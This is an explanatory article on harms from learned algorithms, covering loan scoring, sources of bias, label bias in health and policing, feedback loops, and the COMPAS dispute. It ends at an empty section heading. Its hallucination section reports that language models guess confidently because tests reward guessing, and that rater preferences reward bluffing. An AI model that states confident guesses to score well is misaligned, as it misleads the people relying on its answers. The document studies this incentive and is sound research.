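# Present-day harms from AI algorithms and how they shaped AI ethics research

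## Learned algorithms in use and the harms attributed to them

A learned algorithm is a rule for scoring or sorting cases that a computer derives from recorded examples. Older software followed rules written by programmers. During the 2010s, courts, hospitals, employers, welfare offices and social media companies began using learned algorithms on a large scale. Journalists and researchers soon documented people whom the algorithms had hurt, such as defendants with wrongly high risk scores and patients who missed out on extra care. Writers on the subject use the term "near-term harm" for harm that AI systems already in use cause now or are about to cause. AI ethics, the research field that studies the social effects of AI, took many of its best-known examples from these cases.

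### One loan application, from data to decision

Most of the disputed systems share a basic design, which lending illustrates. Dana, a hypothetical courier, asks a lender for £5,000. The lender has already collected training data, a table with one row for each past borrower. Each row holds features, the facts available when that borrower applied (income, occupation, debts, number of credit cards), and the target, the recorded quantity that the model will predict.

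Choosing the target takes judgement because the lender wants to know who is creditworthy, and no column in the data records that. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) point out in the introduction to their textbook, *Fairness and machine learning*, that the notion of creditworthiness arose from the business of extending credit and is not an intrinsic property of a person. The lender therefore uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in for creditworthiness. In this case the proxy is default, which the lender defines as falling three months behind on payments.

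Training fits the model to these records. A training program starts with arbitrary weights on the features, computes a score between 0 and 1 for every past borrower, and compares each score with the outcome, recorded as 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. One common measure of the mismatch is the squared gap. A borrower who defaulted despite a score of 0.3 adds (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 to the total, and one who repaid with the same score adds 0.09. The program repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce this total, which is called the objective. The textbook's chapter *Classification* shows that the best score for a person with features x is r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of people with exactly those features who default. Lenders have far too few records to calculate that share directly, so the model approximates it.

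The lender also keeps some records out of training to test the finished model. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) also uses a loan system as an example, dividing 1,000 records into 600 for training, 100 for choosing between versions of the model and 300 for the final test.

Dana's score of 0.23 means that about 23 out of a hundred past borrowers with files like hers defaulted. Anything that sets Dana apart from them but isn't included in the features has no effect on her score.

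The lender turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold based on its expected profits and losses. Suppose a repaid loan earns £1,000 on average and a default costs £4,000. Lending to someone whose probability of default is p is then profitable only if 1,000(1 − p) is greater than 4,000p, which means p must be below 0.20. Dana's probability is 0.23, so the lender expects to lose £150 on her loan and refuses it. A lender with smaller losses per default could set the threshold at 0.25 and approve her on the same score.

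A lender might hope to keep all this impartial by deleting sex and ethnicity from the table. *Classification* explains why that often fails. Visiting the website Pinterest is weak evidence of being a woman, but many such weak clues together can identify a person's sex with high accuracy, and a model that would have used the deleted column can find a substitute for it in the others. Disparities can arise without anyone intending them. Amazon defended its choice of neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery on grounds of cost and efficiency, with race no explicit factor. Yet Ingold and Soper, in a 2016 investigation for Bloomberg that the textbook cites, found many US cities in which a Black resident's chance of living in a qualifying area was less than half that of a white resident. (Outsiders do not know how far that system relied on machine learning.)

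### Counting the mistakes

These invented counts show what the threshold of 0.20 might do if 1,000 people applied and someone could find out how each would have repaid.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused (flagged) | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Approved | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags. Here it flags 90 of the 900 who would repay, also 10%, and Dana may be one of those 90. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system fails to flag, here 30 of 100, or 30%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people for whom the outcome occurs, here 70 of 160, or about 44%.

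More than half of the refused applicants would have repaid, even though the false positive rate is only 10%. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The model gets 120 applicants wrong, while approving everybody would get only 100 wrong. The lender still prefers the model because, at the sums above, it earns £690,000 with the model and £500,000 without it.

A real lender never sees the whole table. It can find out whether Dana would repay only by lending to her, so its records don't show when it has hurt applicants by refusing people who would have repaid.

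Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complained in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* of "wildly inconsistent terminology" in research on fair prediction. Suresh and Guttag, for instance, take repayment as the positive outcome, so an applicant who would have repaid but is refused a loan is a false negative in their paper and a false positive in the table above.

A model that generates text, such as one behind a chatbot, fits this scheme only in part. It is trained on vast quantities of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and training favours models that gave a high probability to the one that actually followed. Developers then refine the model, commonly using people's ratings of its answers. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international expert review, improvements in capability increasingly come from this later stage. In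 use, the program draws a word from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. It applies no threshold to decide between yes and no, and for many answers no later event will show whether they were right. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, the error is in the content of a sentence, which a table of refusals and defaults can't record.

### Seven sources of harm

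When a model produces worse outcomes for one group than another, people often blame biased data. Suresh and Guttag argue that this explanation overlooks the choices that produced the data, and that some problems have little to do with data. They list seven sources of harm, roughly in the order they arise as people build and use a system.

*Historical bias* can arise even from perfect records. If employers long kept people of Dana's background out of secure jobs, those people may really have defaulted more often, and an accurate model then extends the old disadvantage to borrowing. *Representation bias* means that the records contain too little data on some group. The lender may have lent to few couriers, or may be using records from one city to score applicants in another. *Measurement bias* comes from the proxies. If one branch phones customers who miss payments and agrees a new schedule,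 while another records the arrears at once, the same behaviour produces different targets, and customers of the stricter branch get higher risk scores.

*Aggregation bias* comes from fitting a single model to people for whom the same fact means different things. A sharp drop in monthly income may be a warning sign for an office worker but routine for a courier. *Learning bias* comes from modelling choices that widen the gaps in performance. The squared-gap objective gives every borrower equal weight, so if couriers make up 2% of the records, even large errors on them barely change the total. Making a model smaller can also widen the gaps. Suresh and Guttag cite work by Hooker and colleagues in which compact models preserved the most frequent patterns but lost accuracy on rarer ones.

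The last two sources appear after training. *Evaluation bias* occurs when the test data do not resemble the people on whom the lender will use the model, and relying on a single overall figure can make it worse. If six of 300 test records were for couriers, a model that failed on all six and on nobody else would still be 98% accurate. *Deployment bias* is a mismatch between the problem a model was built to solve and the way people use it. A manager might use a score designed for small loans to set mortgage rates, or staff who should weigh the score against other evidence might just follow it.

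These sources of harm need different remedies, as Suresh and Guttag show with two imagined models. One misses heart attacks in women, and its performance improves when the developer adds more records of women. The other rates women as less suitable for a job. Adding records of women doesn't help, because the model predicts ratings by human assessors and the new ratings contain the same prejudice. The scheme doesn't include an estimate of how often each source causes harm, and its categories overlap. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether Dana's score was lowered by too few couriers in the records or by the use of one model for all borrowers.

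### Out of the laboratory

Lenders were scoring borrowers statistically long before 2010, and the practice had a respectable record. Gates, Perry and Zorn found in 2002 that automated underwriting of loans was more accurate and less racially disparate than manual underwriting. Barocas and colleagues cite this result near the start of their book.

Such methods came into wider use in the 2010s. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) links near-term concerns to progress in machine learning that brought narrow, specialised systems into work such as medical diagnosis and predictive policing. Errors that would only have disappointed a developer in the laboratory fell on people in courts and hospitals who had no say in the choice of system and who, as Baumann (2025) notes in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, often did not know that a model had played a part. A faulty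 lending model can also harm more customers than one careless loan officer, because it repeats its errors at every branch that uses it.

Automation also made it harder for people to get an explanation of a decision or to appeal it. In the textbook's chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas and colleagues contrast a loan officer, to whom an applicant can point out a mistake in her credit file, with an automated process that may offer no such opportunity. They accept that humans are also opaque and biased, but think this is beside the point because institutions seldom left hiring, credit or admissions to one person's private judgement. Bureaucracies made those decisions, often under procedures that required reasons and allowed challenges, and automation can undermine those procedures.

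Many of these problems can occur without machine learning. The same chapter distinguishes software that applies hand-written rules from models that imitate past human decisions and models that predict an outcome, like the one in Dana's case. In one of its most telling examples, a system for allocating state-provided carers relied on a form with fixed questions. The form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for an amputee. In public debate, people tend to class such cases as AI, and those harmed have little reason to care about the difference. But it matters a good deal to anyone trying to fix the system, because there may be no model to retrain.

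### Five kinds of harm

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed how computing researchers had described harms from algorithms. They found 85 articles through a database search and 125 more by following up references and searching the output of NGOs and professional bodies. After excluding 38, they sorted the remaining 172 articles and frameworks into five kinds of harm. The examples below are invented.

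If Dana was refused unfairly, that was an allocative harm, which is an unfair denial or unequal distribution of resources or opportunities. A recruitment tool also causes allocative harm when it pushes applicants with career breaks to the bottom of a list and the employer reads only the top fifty. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. For example, a bank's telephone line may fail to recognise a regional accent, so the caller has to repeat her account number four times. Representational harm occurs when a system's output demeans, stereotypes or erases a group, as when an image generator given the word "cleaner" produces only women of one ethnicity.

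Interpersonal harms arise when a system damages relationships between people, or a person's privacy, well-being or control over their own life. An employer's fitness app might infer from step counts that a worker is ill and show this to her colleagues in a league table. Social-system harms affect institutions, culture, shared knowledge or the environment, and often no single incident reveals them. A news feed that ranks stories by clicks could badly mislead a town's residents over the years about how much crime there is.

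The boundaries between the categories are loose. Shelby and colleagues found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the articles, because the same system can cause different harms in different uses. A speech recogniser that only annoys a bank customer, for example, can keep someone from getting a job if an employer uses it to assess video interviews. The last two categories are also much more mixed than the others, combining 66 and 68 separate themes, against 10 to 14 for each of the other three. The review measures what researchers wrote about, which is a poor guide to how often people suffer each harm. It drew mainly on academic work with a largely Eurocentric outlook, left out much community advocacy, and finished collecting material in July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT.

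### Near-term harm and deliberate misuse

Prunkl and Whittlestone found that authors used "near-term" in several senses at once. It could refer to the capabilities of today's AI systems or to effects that society already feels, and it also carried assumptions about how certain and how extreme a harm was. Defining near-term harm as harm that systems in use cause now or are about to cause specifies only the systems and the timing. Such harm can be severe and lasting. A refused loan may keep a family out of a house for decades, and Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current systems could have irreversible consequences for inequality. Whether present harms deserve priority over the risks of far more advanced AI is a separate dispute.

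Deliberate misuse differs from the harm done to Dana, who was refused because of the target, records and threshold of the lender's system, not because anyone wished her ill. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write letters in the lender's name also does present-day harm with AI, but that harm comes from the fraudster's intent, and better training data for the loan model would not reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned review by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, puts misuse in its own category, as heise online reports. Shelby and colleagues instead group stalking and non-consensual sexual imagery with losses of privacy that no user intended, under interpersonal harms.

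Some harms result from both a user's misuse of a system and the developer's decisions. If a pupil has an image generator produce a sexual picture of a named classmate, the pupil is the abuser, but the company's decision to release a model that generates such pictures is also part of the cause.

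## What mathematics shows about how training produces harm

Short calculations show how a developer can train a model correctly, on accurate records, and still produce a system that hurts people. Most of the examples below use invented numbers, and each depends on assumptions that a real system may not meet.

### Predicting the wrong thing

A health service has limited places in an extra-care programme and wants to give them to its sickest patients. Its records contain no direct measure of sickness, but they show how much each patient's care cost. It therefore trains a model to predict each patient's cost for the next year and offers a place to everyone whose predicted cost is above £8,000.

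Suppose two groups of patients, A and B, are equally ill, with need scores spread evenly from 0 to 12 in each group. The service spends £1,000 per point of need on patients in A but only 80% as much, £800, on patients in B, perhaps because they live further from a clinic. Suppose also that the model predicts cost perfectly and that patients qualify when their predicted cost is above £8,000. A patient in A then needs a score above 8, while a patient in B needs a score above 10, since 10 × £800 = £8,000. Members of B must be 25% sicker to qualify, and this ratio, 1/0.8 = 1.25, is the same wherever the service sets the threshold. The gap in the number of places can be even larger. Here, a third of group A qualifies but only a sixth of group B, so B gets half as many places for the same amount of illness.

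Better modelling doesn't help, because the model already predicts costs perfectly. More records of patients in B don't help either, because they contain the same spending gap. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would reveal no errors for either group.

Developers often try to improve a model by giving it more features. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that this can make decisions worse when the target is biased, meaning that it differs systematically from the true outcome. Their main example of a biased target is arrest, used as a proxy for crime.

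In a hypothetical example, half the residents of every neighbourhood commit four offences a year and the other half commit one. The police make an arrest for 50% of offences in heavily policed neighbourhoods and 10% in lightly policed ones. The records show only whether a person was arrested at least once during the year.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an arrest in a year, with four offences | 94% | 34% |
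| Chance of an arrest in a year, with one offence | 50% | 10% |
| Share of frequent offenders among people with an arrest | 65% | 77% |
| Chance of another arrest next year, after one this year | 79% | 29% |

Occasional offenders seldom get caught in the lightly policed neighbourhood, so a person arrested there is more likely to be a frequent offender than a person arrested in the heavily policed one. But the person in the heavily policed neighbourhood is much more likely to be arrested again. A model that predicts arrests and uses neighbourhood as a feature will therefore give the higher risk score to the person who probably offends less. Without that feature, it gives both people the same score.

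In general, leaving a feature out reduces the average squared error on the true outcome if, among people who are alike on all the other features, the feature goes up with the proxy and down with the true outcome, or the reverse. The same holds if the feature has no correlation with the true outcome among those people. The simplest version of the proof assumes that predictions change linearly with the feature. When the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, extra features generally help, in line with the usual advice.

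Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tried this on synthetic health records that mimicked real patients and were released after an audit of a hospital algorithm that predicted cost. One model used 150 features to predict future cost. The other used 128, leaving out past spending and the patient's age, sex and race. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it also enrolled more Black patients.

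### Small groups and a single threshold

A model trained on a target that measures the right thing can still work poorly for a minority. For example, a medical test might give scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. In a majority of 900 people, everyone who scores above 50 has the disease and nobody else does. In a minority of 100, the dividing score is 70 instead. The developer must choose one threshold for everybody that makes as few errors as possible.

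A threshold of 50 produces no errors in the majority but wrongly flags the 20 healthy people in the minority who score between 50 and 70. Raising the threshold by one point would spare one of those 20 but miss nine sick people in the majority. Lowering it by one point would add ten false alarms. The best single threshold is therefore 50, with 20 errors among 1,000 people and an overall accuracy of 98%. Accuracy in the minority is 80%. Since 70 of its members are healthy, its false positive rate is 20 in 70, or 29%, compared with zero in the majority.

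More records from the minority would not solve this. With 900 people in each group, any threshold between 50 and 70 would produce 180 errors, because each one-point move would trade nine errors in one group for nine in the other. The developer can eliminate these errors by using two thresholds, or by finding a feature that explains why the disease starts at different scores. In some fields the first option is unavailable. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) contrasts hiring, where it can be illegal to take gender or ethnicity into account, with medicine, where both can matter for interpreting symptoms. Even with separate thresholds, an imperfect model generally cannot match two groups on every error rate at once when their base rates differ. This result became famous through the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal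 defendants.

Small groups face another difficulty, which more records do help with. Suresh and Guttag point out that a model can be less reliable for a group that makes up 5% of the population even when the training data are a representative sample. In a sample of 1,000 people, such a group has 50 members. If a fifth of them have some condition, an estimate of that rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for the other 950 people. A sample of 20,000 would reduce the small group's margin to 2.5 points.

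Many training sets are very unrepresentative. In ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, about 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Shankar and colleagues, cited by Suresh and Guttag, found that a model trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising some categories, such as bridegrooms, in pictures from India or Pakistan than in those from North America or Western Europe.

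### Deleting race or sex from the inputs

Deleting the column for sex from a dataset may not stop a model from treating men and women differently. Barocas and colleagues' textbook warns that many weak clues can together replace the deleted column. In a simple example, each feature, such as shopping at a certain store, applies to 60% of women and 40% of men, and the features are independent of one another within each sex. Guessing "woman" whenever more than half of the features apply, and "man" otherwise, is right 60% of the time with one feature, 75% with 11, 85% with 25 and about 98% with 101. Real features overlap, so it would take more of them to reach the same accuracy, but a large company may have thousands on each customer.

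The recovered information then finds its way into the predictions. If x stands for a person's remaining features and Y for the target, the best prediction without the deleted column is

E(Y | x) = P(woman | x) × E(Y | x, woman) + P(man | x) × E(Y | x, man).

This is an average of the predictions for a woman and for a man, weighted by how likely each sex is given the other features. Suppose an employer trains a model on old interview ratings, in which assessors gave men 70 points and equally able women 60. With the column for sex deleted, a woman whose other features indicate her sex with 98% probability gets 0.98 × 60 + 0.02 × 70 = 60.2, so she regains 0.2 of the 10 points. If her features had indicated her sex with only 60% probability, she would have got 64, and an equally able man with the opposite features would have got 66. A man whose features indicate a woman with 98% probability also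 gets 60.2, so the assessors' prejudice against women now lowers some men's scores too.

Deleting a feature from the data can even do harm. In the disease example, a developer who doesn't know which group a patient belongs to has to use one threshold for everyone, and the minority's false positive rate stays at 29%. Yet in the health records that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined, the model did better without race, sex, age and past spending. The results differ because the target in the disease example was accurate and group membership helped to predict it, whereas the features omitted from the health records model mostly improved the prediction of spending, which was the wrong target.

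### Feedback loops in policing

These examples all treat the records as fixed, but in policing the system's own decisions affect what gets recorded. Suppose that two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police have recorded 11 crimes in North and 10 in South. Each day they send their one patrol to the district with more recorded crime. The patrol finds one crime wherever it goes, and nobody reports any others. After 100 days the records show 111 crimes in North and 10 in South. Every entry describes a real crime, but the records can't be used to compare crime in the two districts because the patrol only went to North.

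In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what might happen if police in Oakland, California, used PredPol, a commercial crime-prediction program, to look for drug crime. The program borrows from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for its area. Lum and Isaac gave it historical police records and used public health data to estimate where drug use actually took place. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) summarises their finding that the program kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods and that its predictions moved well away from the estimated drug use.

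Ensign and colleagues then explained this mathematically with an urn. It contains a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day an officer draws a ball at random, visits the district of that colour and returns the ball. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. This rule is milder than always choosing the district with more recorded crimes, since both districts can still get visits. The model assumes that the officer finds crime at its true rate and, at first, that residents report nothing.

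Suppose the two districts have equal crime and the urn starts with 6 red balls and 4 black ones. The next ball added is red with probability 0.6, which raises the red share to 7/11, or black with probability 0.4, which lowers it to 6/11. The average of the two outcomes is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6, the same as the starting share, and every later step also leaves the average unchanged. In any single run, the share eventually settles at a random value whose probabilities depend only on the starting numbers. Starting from 6 and 4, it ends up between 45% and 75% about two times in three. Starting from 600 and 400, it stays close to 60%. A longer lopsided record therefore keeps the share closer to its starting value, and further patrolling never reveals that the districts are equal.

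A slight difference in crime makes the result more extreme. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% of the time in district B, policing in proportion to crime would give B about 52% of the patrols. In the urn model, B ends up with all of them. From an even split, 52.4% of the new balls belong to B, and once B's share of the urn reaches 52.4%, its share of new balls rises to 54.8%. B's share of new balls is always higher than its share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps growing towards 100%.

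Calls from residents weaken the feedback loop because they also come from districts without a patrol. Ensign and colleagues compared the two Oakland neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents, where estimated drug use was 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Patrols allocated in proportion to those rates would spend 56.7% of their time in the first. When the records contained only what patrols discovered, all patrols ended up there. When discoveries and residents' reports had equal weight, their formula gave a long-run share of about 60%, close to the proportional share. The starting records could misstate the difference between neighbourhoods by more than this. The neighbourhood with the most recorded incidents had 609 and another, chosen at random, had 7, although estimated drug use was only about one and a half times as high in the first.

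Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the records. If patrols go to a district 90% of the time, the police drop 90% of the crimes that patrols discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other district. The police can do this without changing the program. In simulations with PredPol, this filter brought the predictions close to the correct ratio, although they remained noisy. But in both the analysis and the remedy, Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols and residents record crime at its true rate. They acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, in which case their correction might fail.

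### Falsehoods from text generators

There is also a mathematical theory of why chatbots make errors such as stating an invented date with full confidence. The theory starts from calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. The first stage of a chatbot's training, in which it learns to predict the next word, pushes it towards a similar property. Statements should appear in its output about as often as they do in the kind of text it learned from.

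Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a calibrated model must state falsehoods at a certain rate. Suppose the training data contain 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the data. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample is close to the chance that the next item from the same source will be new. About 20% of further birthday statements would therefore be new to the model, and a calibrated model devotes about 20% of its own output to new birthdays. It has no way of working out which of them are right, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. Nearly all of that 20% is therefore false. In general,

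rate of falsehoods ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections.

The corrections shrink as the data grow and as possible falsehoods come to outnumber facts. The proof assumes that the training data contain only true statements, that each document contains at most one fact, that the model receives no prompt, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Most of these conditions make it easier for the model to avoid falsehoods, since real training data also contain errors that it can repeat.

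The theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays or what somebody had for lunch. It doesn't explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules that a model can learn. It also doesn't explain the best-known falsehoods of the time, which were references to articles that don't exist. Kalai and Vempala note that most real articles appear in several places, so the share seen only once should be small. They suggest that a model's limited capacity may be one cause. They also warn that their result doesn't prove falsehoods are inevitable, because later training can reduce them, though it makes the model less calibrated.

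Later training has not eliminated hallucinations, and in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) put much of the blame on how developers score their models. Suppose a test has 100 questions and two models both know the answers to 70. One responds "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets six of the 30 right, and scores 76 while stating 24 falsehoods. When a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", guessing can never lower the expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

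They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating this rule in the question, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, each error loses 3 points. The cautious model still scores 70, and the guesser drops to 76 − 72 = 4.

The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds evidence from actual models. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. When the questions stated the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini did better. Kalai and colleagues also had models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic answer each of 4,326 questions twice, and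 withheld an answer if the two disagreed. Every model then gave fewer false answers but also fewer correct ones, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the safeguard.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, have since shown that calibration matters less than the original theorem suggested. Under similar assumptions, they proved that any model which produces statements absent from its training data will very probably state some falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone won't prevent this as long as the model keeps producing new statements. However, their framework uses an odd definition of truth, in which a statement is true only if it occurs in the source of the training data. A correct conclusion that nobody has written down there therefore counts as false.

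*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a way for users to rate a model's reliability, lists two other explanations. One is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no computable model can give the right answer to every possible input. Kalai and colleagues had replied in 2025 that a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and otherwise output "I don't know". Such a program would never state a falsehood. The two claims are compatible because the program would leave many questions unanswered. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, likewise says that falsehoods are avoidable but that accuracy will never reach 100%.

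The other explanation is the human ratings that developers use in later training. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, so training on their preferences rewards a confident tone over accuracy. That would encourage bluffing even if every public test penalised errors.

Kalai and colleagues show that common tests reward guessing. It is harder to tell how many of the falsehoods in actual use result from this, because a model may also lack the knowledge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues' analysis doesn't separate the two causes, and tries to do so by comparing requests about obscure but real material with requests that have no correct answer.

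### In the data or in the algorithm?

People who argue about whether bias lies in the data or the algorithm often want to know what to fix. In the hiring example, the data are at fault because the old ratings are unfair to women. In the health example, the cost records are accurate and the model predicts them perfectly, but someone wrongly treated cost as a measure of need. The medical test also had flawless data, and its errors came from combining a single threshold with an objective that the majority dominates. The police recorded only real crimes, but the patrol rule determined which crimes they could record. Kalai and Vempala's bound holds even when the training data contain no false statements.

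The question therefore has no general answer, and it is more useful to ask which change would remove the harm. A developer may not know this in advance. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that uses a small sample to estimate how many records a model would need to learn the patterns in each group. The developer can compare these estimates with each other and with the estimate for everyone together to decide whether to collect more data from one group or choose another target.

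Gulamali and colleagues tested the measure on 1,024 patients from a set of health cost records. Among patients at high risk by total cost, the measure differed clearly between Black and White patients, which suggests that the cost target selected different kinds of patients in the two groups. When the target was the number of active chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically significant. In a collection of chest X-rays, using the measure to guide the gathering of extra data reduced the performance gap between groups by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. Earlier research had identified the bias in both cases, so they were easier tests than an unfamiliar system would be.

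### How often the assumptions hold

A proof can show that an 80% spending rate leads to a 25% higher bar, but someone has to check a health service's accounts to see whether it spends at that rate. Researchers have done some of this checking for policing. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite two studies that support the assumption that enforcement depends on place as well as behaviour. Beckett and colleagues found that the concentration of police in certain parts of Seattle led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Cai and colleagues used mobile phone movements to estimate speeding, and found that police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods even after allowing for differences in speeding.

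In other cases the records lack the quantity that matters most, which is why the developer needed a proxy. To decide whether to include neighbourhood in a model of future crime, a developer has to know how it relates to actual offending, including offences that never reach the police. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 felony cases from a large US county and simulated future offences under a range of assumptions. The model worked better without neighbourhood if people from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests, and better with it if they were sufficiently more likely to offend, but the arrest records could not show which was true.

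The bound for text generators depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, and Kalai and Vempala illustrate it with imagined figures. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), by contrast, measured models' answers and found that 75.3% of the wrong ones expressed no doubt. Doubt was also a poor guide for the reader, since 64% of the answers that expressed it were wrong, compared with 40% of those that did not.

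## The COMPAS dispute and why error rates could not all be equal

A dispute over a product called COMPAS led to the proof that an imperfect model generally cannot match two groups on every error rate. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk score that the American company Northpointe, now equivant, sells to courts and probation services. It rates defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend, using facts such as age and criminal record but not race. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe and several academics denied it. Both sides used the same records and agreed on most of the figures, but disagreed about which figures would reveal bias.

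### ProPublica's audit

ProPublica chose Broward County, Florida, because it was a large jurisdiction that used COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters got the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request to the sheriff's office. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and used names and dates of birth to match them with criminal records from the county clerk's website. They found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

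For most of its analysis, ProPublica defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years for an offence committed after the one that led to the score. It excluded traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances and arrests for missing a court hearing. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated medium and high scores together as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide noted that supervision agencies took more interest in both than in low scores.

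The reporters had two years of records for 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or white. In the table, "flagged" means a medium or high score.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
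| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest, and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who had none. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, it failed to flag white defendants more often than Black ones, missing almost half of the white defendants. When ProPublica counted only the "high" label as a flag, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew.

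ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants with similar criminal records, ages and later arrests. This result is less secure than the counts because the regression behind it grouped ages into three broad bands. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in courts, notes that Black defendants in US data tend to be younger, so age differences within each band could account for some of the gap.

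ProPublica also mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year samples, as Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. This inflated the base rates and the predictive values. It had little effect on the two error rates, because one is calculated only among reoffenders and the other only among non-reoffenders.

### The replies

The company equivant rejected the finding of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica*. It relied on the last row of the table, which shows that flagged defendants in the two groups were arrested again at similar rates, 63% and 59%. This property is known as predictive parity. The company argued that unequal error rates naturally result from applying an unbiased rule to groups with different distributions of scores. It also considered those rates of no practical use to people working in criminal justice. A judge who sees a score of 7 wants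 to know how often people with that score reoffend, and can't yet know whether this defendant will.

In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reached the same conclusion as the company but did not endorse its product. Lowenkamp worked for the administrative office of the federal courts, which had developed its own risk score. They reanalysed 5,278 of ProPublica's cases by the standards psychologists use to check educational tests for bias. The rate of new arrests was 35% for Black and 29% for white defendants with low scores, 56% and 53% with medium scores, and 75% and 73% with high scores. Once they took the score into account, adding a defendant's race did not improve the prediction by a statistically significant amount.

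They also objected that Northpointe had designed these scales for people under supervision after conviction, whereas ProPublica studied people awaiting trial. That is a fair criticism of Broward County, which used the scales this way, but it doesn't show that ProPublica miscounted. Another objection was that ProPublica had merged the medium and high categories. Yet when Flores and colleagues flagged only the high scores, they still found a higher false positive rate for Black defendants (14%) than for white ones (5%).

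ProPublica replied that the company was judging the score from the court's perspective. The statistician Andrew Gelman told its reporters that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still be biased from the defendant's. ProPublica confused the two perspectives in the same reply, writing that 45% of the Black defendants rated higher risk were misclassified. The correct figure is 37%, or 805 of 2,174. The 45% is the share of Black defendants with no new arrest who had been rated higher risk.

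### Why the rates had to differ

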